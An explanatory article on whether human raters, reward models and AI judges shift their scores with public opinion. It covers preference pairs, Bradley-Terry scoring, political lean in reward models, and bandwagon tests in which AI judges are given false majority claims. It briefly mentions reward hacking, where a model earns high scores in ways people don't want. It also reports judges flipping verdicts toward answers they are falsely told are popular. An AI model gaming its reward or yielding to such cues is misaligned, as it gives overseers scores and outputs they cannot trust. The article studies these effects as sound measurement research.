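# Do AI graders and human raters drift toward prevailing opinion when they score model outputs?

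## How model outputs are scored and what counts as drift toward prevailing opinion

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce many different answers to the same question. Developers need to tell which answers are better, both to train the model and to compare it with other models. Another program can often check arithmetic or computer code, but no such check exists for much of what people ask, such as whether a policy is fair or how to word a letter, so developers rely on judgement. They may use raters, who are people who score outputs or pick the better of two. They may also use a reward model, which learns from raters' choices to predict how much they would like an output, or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to do the scoring.

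People change their minds about politics, morals and manners, and chatbots answer questions about all of these. The scores given to those answers might therefore shift with public opinion, even if the answers stay the same. That would matter to anyone who compares leaderboard scores from two years apart, or who trains a new model on three-year-old labels. Other effects are also easy to mistake for this kind of drift.

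### From a choice between two answers to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a model on judgements. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and optimising hard against a proxy tends to go wrong.

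The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer the rater chose. Raters choose between answers because, as Lambert notes, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Some interfaces offer five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic interface had eight points and no option for a tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. The winning answer need not be correct, because the label records only that one person, on one occasion, thought it was better than the other answer.

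A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns these wins and losses into numbers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives an answer. Then the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))}}$$

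Only the gap between the two scores matters. At a gap of 0, the two answers are equally likely to win. The higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and about 88% at a gap of 2. During training, the algorithm computes $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ for every pair and adjusts the weights to make the average small. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model puts the chosen answer 1 point ahead and 1.31 if it puts it 1 point behind.

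Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute value. A study of change over time therefore can't compare a score of 3.2 from a 2024 reward model with a score of 2.7 from its 2026 successor, but it can compare the two models' score gaps and win rates.

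An AI judge needs only a prompt, not training on preference pairs. Lambert reproduces the prompt for MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. It contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the answers, and finish with a code for A, B or a tie. Many developers now also use AI judges to create preference data. Lambert writes that the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, so outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial model's training signal could change with public opinion through human raters.

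The same kinds of score are also used for evaluation, which doesn't change the model's weights. Evaluation is the main use of AI judges in healthcare. Of the 49 articles in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 used AI judges only to assess outputs, 9 used them inside a system of several cooperating models, and 3 used them as a training signal. Chatbot companies show two answers to some of their own users and record which one they choose. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard, collects comparisons from visitors and lets them declare a tie. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena's annualised revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it launched a comparison service for businesses.

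### Most people, but which people?

Prevailing opinion is the view that most members of a named population hold at a named time. The term is nearly useless unless the population is named. In an invented example, a model's answer favours charging drivers to enter a city centre. National support for the charge is 55%. Support is 70% among the chatbot platform's users, who are younger and live in cities, but only 42% in the rater pool (all the people whose ratings the developer collects for one purpose in one period). An AI judge's prompt also includes the claim that "80% of people support the charge", which is not based on any survey. If national support rises over a year while support in the rater pool falls, and the answer's win rate also falls, the score has moved in the same direction as opinion in the rater pool and in the opposite direction to national opinion.

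Averaging over many raters doesn't remove the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on who took part and how the developer combined the labels, rather than a neutral "human preference". *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) used Pew Research Center polls to examine how sensitive the learned ranking of the options is to the mix of people behind the preference pairs. On many questions, the groups answered so similarly that one common reward model would have been enough. Opinions of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris were among the exceptions, where the learned ranking differed from the ranking by average reward. So the choice of population probably matters most on the contested questions that a study of public opinion would pick.

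A rater's nationality can affect even judgements that sound less political, such as how toxic a comment is. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which crowd workers from 50 countries scored the same social media comments for toxicity, and a rater's nationality significantly affected how hateful the comments seemed. If a firm moved its rating work from one country to another, its scores could therefore shift even if opinion in both countries stayed the same.

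### Four things that look alike

In another invented example, answer A argues for a tax on sugary drinks and answer B argues against it. A developer has both answers scored in January 2025 and again, unchanged, in January 2026.

If a reward model scores A above B by the same margin on both dates, it has a standing lean, a constant tilt toward one view. Researchers can measure a lean at a single date. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) does so by converting a reward model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into a distribution of opinion, then comparing it with the distributions among all respondents and among particular demographic groups. A close match at one date shows where the reward model stands, but not whether it moved there, because public opinion may have shifted to match a grader that stayed the same.

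A bandwagon effect is a change of verdict caused by being told what the majority thinks. For example, an AI judge picks B, then switches to A when a researcher adds "most people prefer A" to the prompt. The added sentence may be false, and public opinion has not changed between the two verdicts. The switch shows that a majority cue can sway this grader, which is a possible mechanism for drift, but it doesn't show whether the grader encounters such cues in ordinary use.

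Severity is how harshly a rater scores in general, whatever view the item expresses. If the 2025 raters gave A a 4 and the 2026 raters give it a 5, and B has also gone up by a point, the raters have become more lenient and the rise has nothing to do with the tax. Severity can differ widely between raters. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored the same 148 submissions, and their average scores ran from 3.05 to 5.36 even though they ranked the work somewhat similarly (correlations of 0.35 to 0.55). AI judges differ at least as much. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve of them mark Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1000, and the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart. All twelve correlated about equally well with the human marks (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the gap.

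Psychometricians have a standard model for separating severity from quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models that rate summaries of texts. For rater $j$, summary $s$ and a dimension of quality $a$,

$$\ln \frac{\Pr(k+1 \text{ points})}{\Pr(k \text{ points})} = Q_s - H_j - D_a - T_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives $k+1$ points rather than $k$. On the right, $Q_s$ is the quality of the summary, $H_j$ the severity of the rater, $D_a$ the difficulty of earning high marks on that dimension, and $T_k$ the difficulty of that step on the scale. If the same rater scores two summaries on the same dimension, subtracting one equation from the other at the same step cancels $H_j$, which is a good reason to work with comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for training software agents on live human scores, uses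 similar reasoning. It compares only scores from within the same five seconds because people's standards shift during a session.

However, the subtraction removes only severity that applies equally to everything. A rater pool may become stricter only about political answers, or only about answers that argue for one side, and this would still affect the comparisons. Replacing an AI judge can also produce score changes that look like a shift in public attitudes. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had 33 language models rate social media comments for hatefulness and found that models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to set a higher bar for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). A platform that switched to a more capable AI judge might well record less hatred in the same comments, which readers could mistake for society becoming more tolerant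 of insults.

Drift is a change over time in the score given to the same item. It is drift toward prevailing opinion when the score moves in the direction that prevailing opinion on the item's subject has moved. In the sugar example, national support for the tax rises during 2025 and A beats B more often in 2026 than it did before, while results for pairs on other subjects stay steady. The item's text must be identical on both dates. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording can flip a reward model's preference even if the meaning stays the same, so even a light edit to A would spoil the test.

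Researchers often assume that preferences change over time. Lambert writes that they "constantly drift", and Zhang and colleagues note that a rater who sees the same comment again after a long enough time may label it differently because the rater's beliefs have evolved. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit mathematical treatment. It adds time to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,t)$, and gives older pairs less weight in training. With a discount factor of 0.9 per time step, a pair ten steps older counts about 35% as much. The method handles drift well in tests, but the researchers created that drift themselves, for instance by switching reward models partway through a dataset. The tests are therefore evidence about how to handle changing preferences, but they don't measure how far real raters have moved.

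### Pass-through

A measure of size is needed as well as of direction. Pass-through is the change in a score divided by the change in public support for the view that the output expresses. All the figures here are invented:

| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National support for the sugar tax | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Win rate of answer A against answer B | 45% | 51% | +6 points |
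| Average win rate in comparable pairs, on issues where opinion stood still | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

The raw pass-through is 6/15, or 0.4. But answers of the same general type gained 2 points on issues where the public hadn't moved, perhaps because raters had come to like the layout that these answers share with A. Those 2 points have no claim to be an effect of opinion, so

$$\text{adjusted pass-through} = \frac{6-2}{15} \approx 0.27$$

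Answer A's win rate rose by a little under three points for every ten-point rise in public support for the tax, a ratio of just under 0.3. A ratio of 0 would mean that scores did not change with opinion, 1 that they moved with it point for point, and a negative ratio that they moved in the opposite direction.

The adjustment works only if A would have gained the same 2 points as the comparison pairs had opinion on the tax not changed. If the comparison pairs were about cookery and raters had become more generous to political answers in particular, the remaining 4 points would still include the effect of that generosity. Testing several issues is better than testing one, ideally with support rising on some and falling on others, because a general trend in the scores cannot move them in both directions.

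The adjusted pass-through also depends on which population's opinion is used for comparison. If support among the platform's own users rose only from 60% to 65% in the same year, measuring the same votes against those users would give an adjusted pass-through of 4/5, or 0.8.

Sampling error also makes the estimate uncertain. With 1,000 independent votes behind each of the four win rates, the 95% margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 6 points, and the adjusted pass-through could lie anywhere from roughly −0.15 to 0.68. Narrowing this range to between 0.14 and 0.40 takes about 10,000 votes per win rate, even when the survey figures are treated as exact. A small study may therefore fail to detect drift that exists.

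Equal changes in percentage points also don't always mean equal changes in preference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 45% to 51% changes the gap between the two answers' scores by 0.24, but a rise from 90% to 96% changes it by 0.98. Two studies can therefore report the same pass-through for shifts of very different strength, so they should report the starting win rate too.

### When the evidence moves too

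Suppose that in mid-2025 a large, careful study finds that a sugar tax sharply reduced diabetes where a government had tried it. Public support rises from 40% to 55%, largely because people hear about the study. Raters hear about it too, and A's win rate rises from 45% to 51%. The same calculation as before again gives 0.27, but the raters may have corrected a mistake rather than given in to popular opinion.

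The definition survives this case, but only as a description. Pass-through records that scores and opinion moved together; it doesn't record why. Son and colleagues list new information, a change in the people asked, and social influence among the reasons why preferences shift, and any of them can produce a positive pass-through. Only social influence amounts to conformity in the everyday sense. (A change in the people asked raises its own question, whether individual raters changed their minds or the pool changed its members.)

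Researchers can partly separate the effect of the study from the effect of public opinion by splitting the item into two answers. One claims only that the tax lowers sugar consumption, and the other claims only that the state has a right to steer what people drink. If raters are responding to the study, the factual answer's score should rise much more than the moral answer's. Timing also helps if the study appears in June and the polls don't shift until October, because raters who respond to evidence should change their scores before those who follow opinion. But neither test fully separates the two effects, because people's values depend partly on their beliefs about facts.

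Cases where opinion moves away from the evidence are more informative than the sugar case because correction and conformity predict different results. If a false rumour turns the public against a safe food additive, raters who follow the evidence will still prefer the accurate answer, while raters who follow public opinion will start to mark it down.

A frozen item, an output that researchers keep unchanged and have scored again later, can go out of date. Suppose answer A, written in 2024, includes the sentence "no large study has yet tested such a tax", and by 2026 that sentence is false. A conscientious rater should take marks off for it, just as the public is coming round to A's conclusion. The lost marks will partly offset any gain from the shift in opinion, so the pass-through will look smaller than the raters' real change of opinion.

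### Graders that cannot drift

A reward model whose weights don't change gives the same text the same score in any year, apart from trivial rounding in the hardware, so its pass-through is zero however public opinion moves. It can still become outdated, because the labels that trained it record what certain people preferred at a certain time. Zhang and colleagues observe that models trained on such labels will struggle to reflect new beliefs until somebody annotates the data again. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which preferences shift but the reward model does not, which leads to misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where the language model earns high scores in ways that people don't want.

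According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), developers typically have to train a new reward model or retrain the old one when preference data arrive from new people or new subject areas. If the replacement scores answer A higher relative to B than the old one did, a chart of A's win rate will show a jump on the day of the switch. That jump may not reflect a change in public opinion, because the replacement usually differs in its underlying language model and training recipe as well as its labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, a developer would have to train two reward models in exactly the same way, one on the old labels and one on the new. Even then, a difference might come from who the raters were rather than from a change in opinion.

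AI judges are harder to keep constant. Many run on a provider's servers. Sunkavalli calls such judges "mutable instruments", and the provider withdrew one of the study's twelve while the study was under way. A judge that can search the web might retrieve that day's polls even if its weights have not changed for a year. If researchers fix the model, version and prompt and keep out new information, an AI judge becomes a frozen rater, a fixed standard against which they can measure people. It may still have a strong lean, but a constant lean cancels out when researchers measure change between two dates.

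## Reward models compared with opinion surveys

A reward model with fixed weights favors certain answers to many public questions, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers can compare its scores with survey answers. They have also traced some of these leanings to the language model the developer started from. When a reward model's leaning resembles public opinion, the raters may therefore have had little to do with it, which complicates any claim that reward models follow a majority.

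### From a survey question to an opinion distribution

*Reward Model Perspectives* covers seven open reward models, including UltraRM, Starling and three from the OpenAssistant project. Its main test uses OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. One question is whether it will be good or bad for the country that, by 2050, black, Asian, Hispanic and other minority Americans will make up most of the population. For each option, the reward model scores a prompt containing the question, the numbered list of options, and that option as the answer.

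A softmax function turns the scores into shares. For question $q$ and option $\omega$,

$$P(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that four options running from "very good" to "very bad" score 1.2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The reward model's opinion distribution is then about 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If the public split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, one distribution turns into the other when people move along the scale by 0.4 of a step on average. This average is the Wasserstein distance $W$. With $N$ options the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so

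$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1} = 1 - \frac{0.4}{3} \approx 0.87$$

The study averages this figure over all the questions, first for all respondents and then for each group in turn.

The seven reward models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under \$30,000 and those who named a party other than the main ones also ranked high, ahead of some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and close to zero for citizenship, at 0.05.

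How close a reward model came to people in general depended mostly on which reward model it was. On PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from many countries, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. (PRISM's options have no natural order, so the study used another distance there, the Jensen-Shannon distance.)

Even an alignment of 0.93 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. In the invented example, a reward model that gave all four options the same score would have an alignment of 0.97 with the public, higher than the 0.87 of the model whose scores differ. Doubling every score in the example keeps the options in the same order but lowers the alignment from 0.87 to 0.80. So the measure partly depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are. This could also explain some of the group results, because a reward model with nearly equal scores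 would be closer to groups whose answers are spread out than to groups whose answers cluster at one end of the scale. Adding a dummy reward model with equal scores to the comparison would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

Most reward models in the study matched a target group less well when the prompt specified that group. The prompts took three forms: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in. The effect sizes were small, from 0.06 to 0.15. The study tested prompts about groups rather than dates, but it gives little reason to think that adding "answer as the American public of 2026" would update an old reward model.

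### A lean without political labels

Scoring opposed political statements tests a reward model for political lean more directly than scoring survey options does. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic and similar in style and length. They scored the statements with three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the largest model had the strongest lean, although the models also differed in training data and method.

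The researchers then trained reward models solely to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and used four datasets: scientific facts, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and 4,000 simple true and false statements written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher.

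An audit found political content in only about 2% of one training dataset and under 1% of the others, and the researchers removed it before training, so it is an unlikely cause of the left lean. They also checked whether style explained the lean, for instance if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations. A simple model that uses only short runs of words reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets. The cause remains unknown. But these reward models weren't trained on any rater's political preferences, so a left lean in an ordinary reward model isn't proof that its raters leaned left.

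The lean also varied by subject. In both kinds of reward model it was strong on labour unions and renewable energy, while right-leaning statements did better on taxes. Most Americans may well lean left on one issue and right on another, so checking whether the scores match majority opinion requires polls on each issue. Fulay and colleagues compared the two statements in each pair with each other, not with public opinion.

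Reward models favour left-leaning statements yet come closest to people in the comparatively conservative South, which is odd. Both studies included UltraRM, so the choice of reward models can't fully explain the difference. But the tests measure different things. The survey comparison averages over hundreds of questions, including ones about science and personal relationships that don't necessarily divide people by party, and it favours evenly spread scores. The paired statements isolate the contrast between left and right. A developer therefore can't use the result of one test to predict the result of the other.

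### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the starting model's values remains after this training. The study tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts that asked for a single word, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

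The analysis used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, freedom, ability) and with communion (love, family, friendship). On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized, with averages about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In one earlier comparison, the top answers were variants of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama, even though the same developer had used the same preference data on both base models.

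The difference existed before reward training. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which had not been trained on preference data, showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to the agency and communion words.

To test whether preference data could remove the gap between reward models built on different base models, Christian and colleagues trained their own on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings and data. The gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although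 that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

The experiment concerns agency and communion rather than party politics, so it doesn't explain the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found. But if a developer replaced a Gemma-based reward model with a Llama-based one, answers about freedom might score higher relative to answers about family, even with the same labels and raters.

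A base model released in 2026 has probably learned from text that didn't exist in 2024, so a reward model built on it could pick up newer public attitudes without any new labels. Comparing Llama with Gemma can't test this, because the two differ in much more than the date of their training text.

### How pooled choices favour a majority

Raters' opinions do reach the scores through the preference pairs, and the way training pools those pairs affects whose opinions count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* analyses this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Similar reasoning applies to RLHF. Given enough data, training ranks the answers by their normalised Borda count, named after a voting rule. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

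$$\text{NBC}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

It is the chance that a random rater prefers $y$ to an alternative $y'$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of answers in the dataset.

The count registers how often an answer wins, and this can hide how much it matters to the people who dislike it. In the paper's example, 90% of raters slightly prefer answer 2, valuing it at 1 against 0.5 for answer 1. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive and value it at −10, against 0.5 for answer 1. On average, answer 1 is better:

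$$\bar r_1 = 0.5, \qquad \bar r_2 = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -0.1$$

But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a member of the majority has a 62% chance of choosing answer 2, and a member of the minority has almost no chance of choosing it. Answer 2 therefore wins about $0.9 \times 0.62 = 56\%$ of comparisons and ranks higher. Each comparison by a minority member counts as at most one loss for answer 2, however strongly that member objects.

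The learned ranking follows the majority of choices, which needn't match the majority of people. With the same strengths of feeling, answer 2 wins more than half the comparisons only if its mild supporters make up at least 80% of the rater pool. At 70% it would lose, because mild supporters often choose the other answer, while the offended minority almost never chooses answer 2. So if support for answer 2 among the raters rose from 78% to 83%, the learned ranking would flip, even though a large majority of them favoured answer 2 both before and after the shift.

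The ranking can also flip even if no rater's preferences change. In another of the paper's examples, two equally large groups of raters disagree about which of two answers is better, and the dataset also contains a third answer. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. This would happen even with unlimited data, because the first answer does better against the third than the second does, and those comparisons now count for more. A developer who compares reward models from two years therefore needs to know both whether the raters changed and whether the mix of answers they were shown changed.

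A Pew question put to 5,101 people shows the same sensitivity with real opinions. It asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A, "very likely", to D, "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party valued each option, then calculated which would come first. When all alternatives were sampled equally often, C ranked first by Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. D had the highest average reward and was the first choice of Republicans, who made up 45% of the sample. A moderate change in how often each alternative appeared moved C out of first place. The calculation relies on a model of how people choose and involved no trained reward model.

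### From a small shift in preference to a large shift in outputs

Training can turn a modest change in raters' preferences into a much larger change in what a model writes. The penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point has a strength, $\beta$. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

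Here is an illustrative calculation with invented preferences. The starting model gives answers A and B equally often, $\beta$ is 0.1, and 45% of raters' choices favour A. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 45% into a score gap of $\ln(0.45/0.55) \approx -0.20$. Dividing by 0.1 gives −2.0, so A's share of the trained model's outputs is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2.0}} \approx 12\%$$

If the preference for A then rises to 55%, the same steps give a share of about 88%. Ten points of preference have become 76 points of output. The multiplier depends heavily on $\beta$:

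| Penalty strength $\beta$ | A's share of outputs at 45% preference | A's share at 55% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 98% |

In the sugar-tax example, the shift that remained after adjustment was only 4 points. If a shift of that size moved the preference for A from 48% to 52%, A's share would rise from 31% to 69% at a $\beta$ of 0.1. So even if only a small part of a change in public opinion carries over to ratings, the effect on the model can still be large.

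The starting model also matters. If it gave A only 5% of the time, the rise in preference for A from 45% to 55% would increase A's share from under 1% to 28%, so the model would still give B most of the time.

This arithmetic conflicts with the claim in *Reward Model Perspectives* that any two reward models that rank answers in the same order will produce the same trained language model. At a $\beta$ of 1, a 55% preference for A leads the trained model to produce A 55% of the time, and a 95% preference leads it to produce A 95% of the time, though the ranking is the same. Drift in a reward model can therefore affect the trained model by changing the size of the gap between answers, even if their order stays the same.

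### What happened in actual training runs

The formula describes where training would end if it reached its optimum. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured what happened in practice. They use "drift" to mean a change between successive saved copies of a model during training, not over calendar time. They asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched manual ones in 92% of the 100 cases checked.

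Most of the shift in the models' answers came before they trained on any preference data. In supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Nearly all of that rise came within the first tenth of training. The same model's support for immigration rose by 15 points when it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples. These shifts match the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

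Bhatia and colleagues then trained on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and report "minimal to no" further change. That fits their results on abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points. It fits less well on climate change, where support rose by 20 points with PPO (the classic algorithm for RLHF) and 27 with SimPO (a simpler method without a reference model), but only 1 with DPO. The PPO and SimPO shifts are smaller than the largest shift during fine-tuning, but a 27-point shift would not be minimal in an opinion poll.

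The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the winning and losing answers in these datasets usually taking much the same stance. The answers differ in length, tone or style, so the data contain little information about which side raters favour. To test this, the researchers had another model write supportive and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and always marked the supportive answer as the winner. Support for immigration then rose by 53 points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, but didn't change under PPO. When they marked the opposing answers as winners instead, support under PPO fell by 2 points.

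In theory, PPO and DPO aim for the same optimum, and a dataset in which one side always wins should push both much further than the 55% preference in the illustration. The gap between 53 points and zero shows how much the result depends on the algorithm and its settings. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weaker penalties produced larger shifts in their tests. The multiplier in the illustration is therefore best read as what training could do under favourable conditions. A change in raters' politics can have much effect only if the data include pairs of answers that take opposite sides, and ordinary preference datasets seem to contain few of them.

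### Comparing reward models from different years

Each of these results describes graders or training runs in a single period. The survey comparison mixes dates, since OpinionQA appeared in 2023 and the reward models ran between March and November 2024. None of the five studies trains the same reward model on preferences from two different years.

The controlled runs by Christian and colleagues suggest that such a comparison would need something like 100,000 labels for each year, even with the base model and training settings held fixed, since smaller sets leave more of the base model's own values in the scores. Raters in both years would have to judge the same pairs, because the Borda count depends on which alternatives they see. Many of those pairs would need to contrast opposing views, which most pairs in today's datasets don't do.

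Researchers would also need to choose test questions carefully. Fulay and colleagues point out that a factual matter can become political, as climate change did, and that a political one can stop being controversial. A statement that marked someone as left-leaning in 2024 may be widely accepted a few years later, so researchers should poll the public on the exact test statements in both years.

Finally, they would have to train several reward models on each year's labels, because two training runs on identical data can also produce different scores. Suppose the score gap between two opposed answers varied by 0.3 between runs on the same labels. If they trained only one model per year, a change of 0.2 in that gap from 2024 to 2026 would not be evidence of drift.

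## AI judges that are told what most people think

A reward model usually receives only a prompt and an answer. An AI judge also receives instructions and any other text a researcher adds, so the researcher can tell it what most people think and see whether its verdict changes. These experiments measure the bandwagon effect, a possible mechanism for drift.

### One added sentence

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested how AI judges respond to claims about majority opinion. A judge first compared two answers to a question, then received the same prompt with an extra sentence, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question". The test, run in October 2026, used 439 pairs of answers from public preference datasets, on subjects from computer code to role play. The researchers invented the majorities of 60,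 70, 80 and 90% and always attached them to the answer that the dataset marks as worse.

Some verdicts would change anyway, because a language model can give different outputs when it receives the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore also repeat the original prompt without the extra sentence. If $R$ is the share of verdicts that survive the added sentence and $C$ is the share that survive a plain repeat, then

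$$\text{excess} = (1-R) - (1-C) = C - R$$

Suppose the sentence alone would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance alone would change 10. Chance will reverse about 2 of those 20 changes and change about 8 of the other 80 verdicts, so the researchers see 26 changes with the sentence and 10 without it. The excess is 16 per 100, below the true effect of 20. The excess can understate the effect on an inconsistent judge, but it doesn't overstate it as long as chance changes verdicts at the same rate in both runs.

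The excess counts changes in either direction. Measuring movement toward a majority also requires the net change, which is the rise in the share of verdicts for the answer that the sentence favours.

The test comes from CALM, a collection of tests for twelve biases that Ye, Wang and colleagues applied to six judges of that period in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). The judges kept 61% to 79% of their verdicts when the prompt included a majority claim, compared with 86% to 93% when they were simply asked again. Per 100 verdicts, the claim changed 13 more than a plain repeat did for GPT-4o, about 30 more for Claude 3.5, and around 20 more for each of the other four judges. The size of the claimed majority made little difference. Being able to recognise the claim evidently didn't protect Claude 3.5, which identified it in 92% of cases when asked to look for biases in judging prompts, but changed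 more verdicts as a judge than any of the others.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give them a chance to dismiss an irrelevant claim. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested two of them in April 2025. DeepSeek-R1 has a close relative without this kind of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b is a reasoning version of Llama 3.3. GPT-4o served as a further comparison. Four datasets contain pairs of answers with a preferred one, and four contain exam questions with ten options and one correct answer. The researchers inserted a false statement that most people favoured a wrong answer, and accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

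| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Maths | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −36 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −10 | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −45 | −36 | −30 | −19 | −2 | −6 | −1 | −4 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −44 | −35 | −12 | −20 | 0 | +2 | −7 | −7 |
| Llama 3.3 | −56 | −32 | −30 | −28 | −6 | +8 | −3 | +3 |
| GPT-4o | −11 | −7 | −7 | −4 | +1 | −10 | +3 | +2 |

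The effect on the preference datasets (the first four columns) was large. On Emerton, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%, so most of the time it chose the worse answer, which it had been told was popular.

Within each model family, the majority claim affected the reasoning model less than the ordinary one. Averaged over the four preference datasets, DeepSeek-R1 lost 20.5 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 32.5, while R1-70b lost 27.8 and Llama 3.3 lost 36.5. Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models "tend to be more vulnerable" to the majority claim, but that is true only in comparison with GPT-4o. It also seems to conflict with their statement that reasoning models do better than ordinary models on factual questions.

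The second statement is about accuracy rather than how much the false claim changed it. In maths, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92% to 82% and DeepSeek-V3 from 56% to 54%, so R1 lost more but was still far more accurate. Averaged over the four factual subjects, no judge lost more than about 3 points. R1-70b doesn't fit the second statement, because after the false claim it answered about 52% of the factual questions correctly, compared with about 56% for Llama 3.3.

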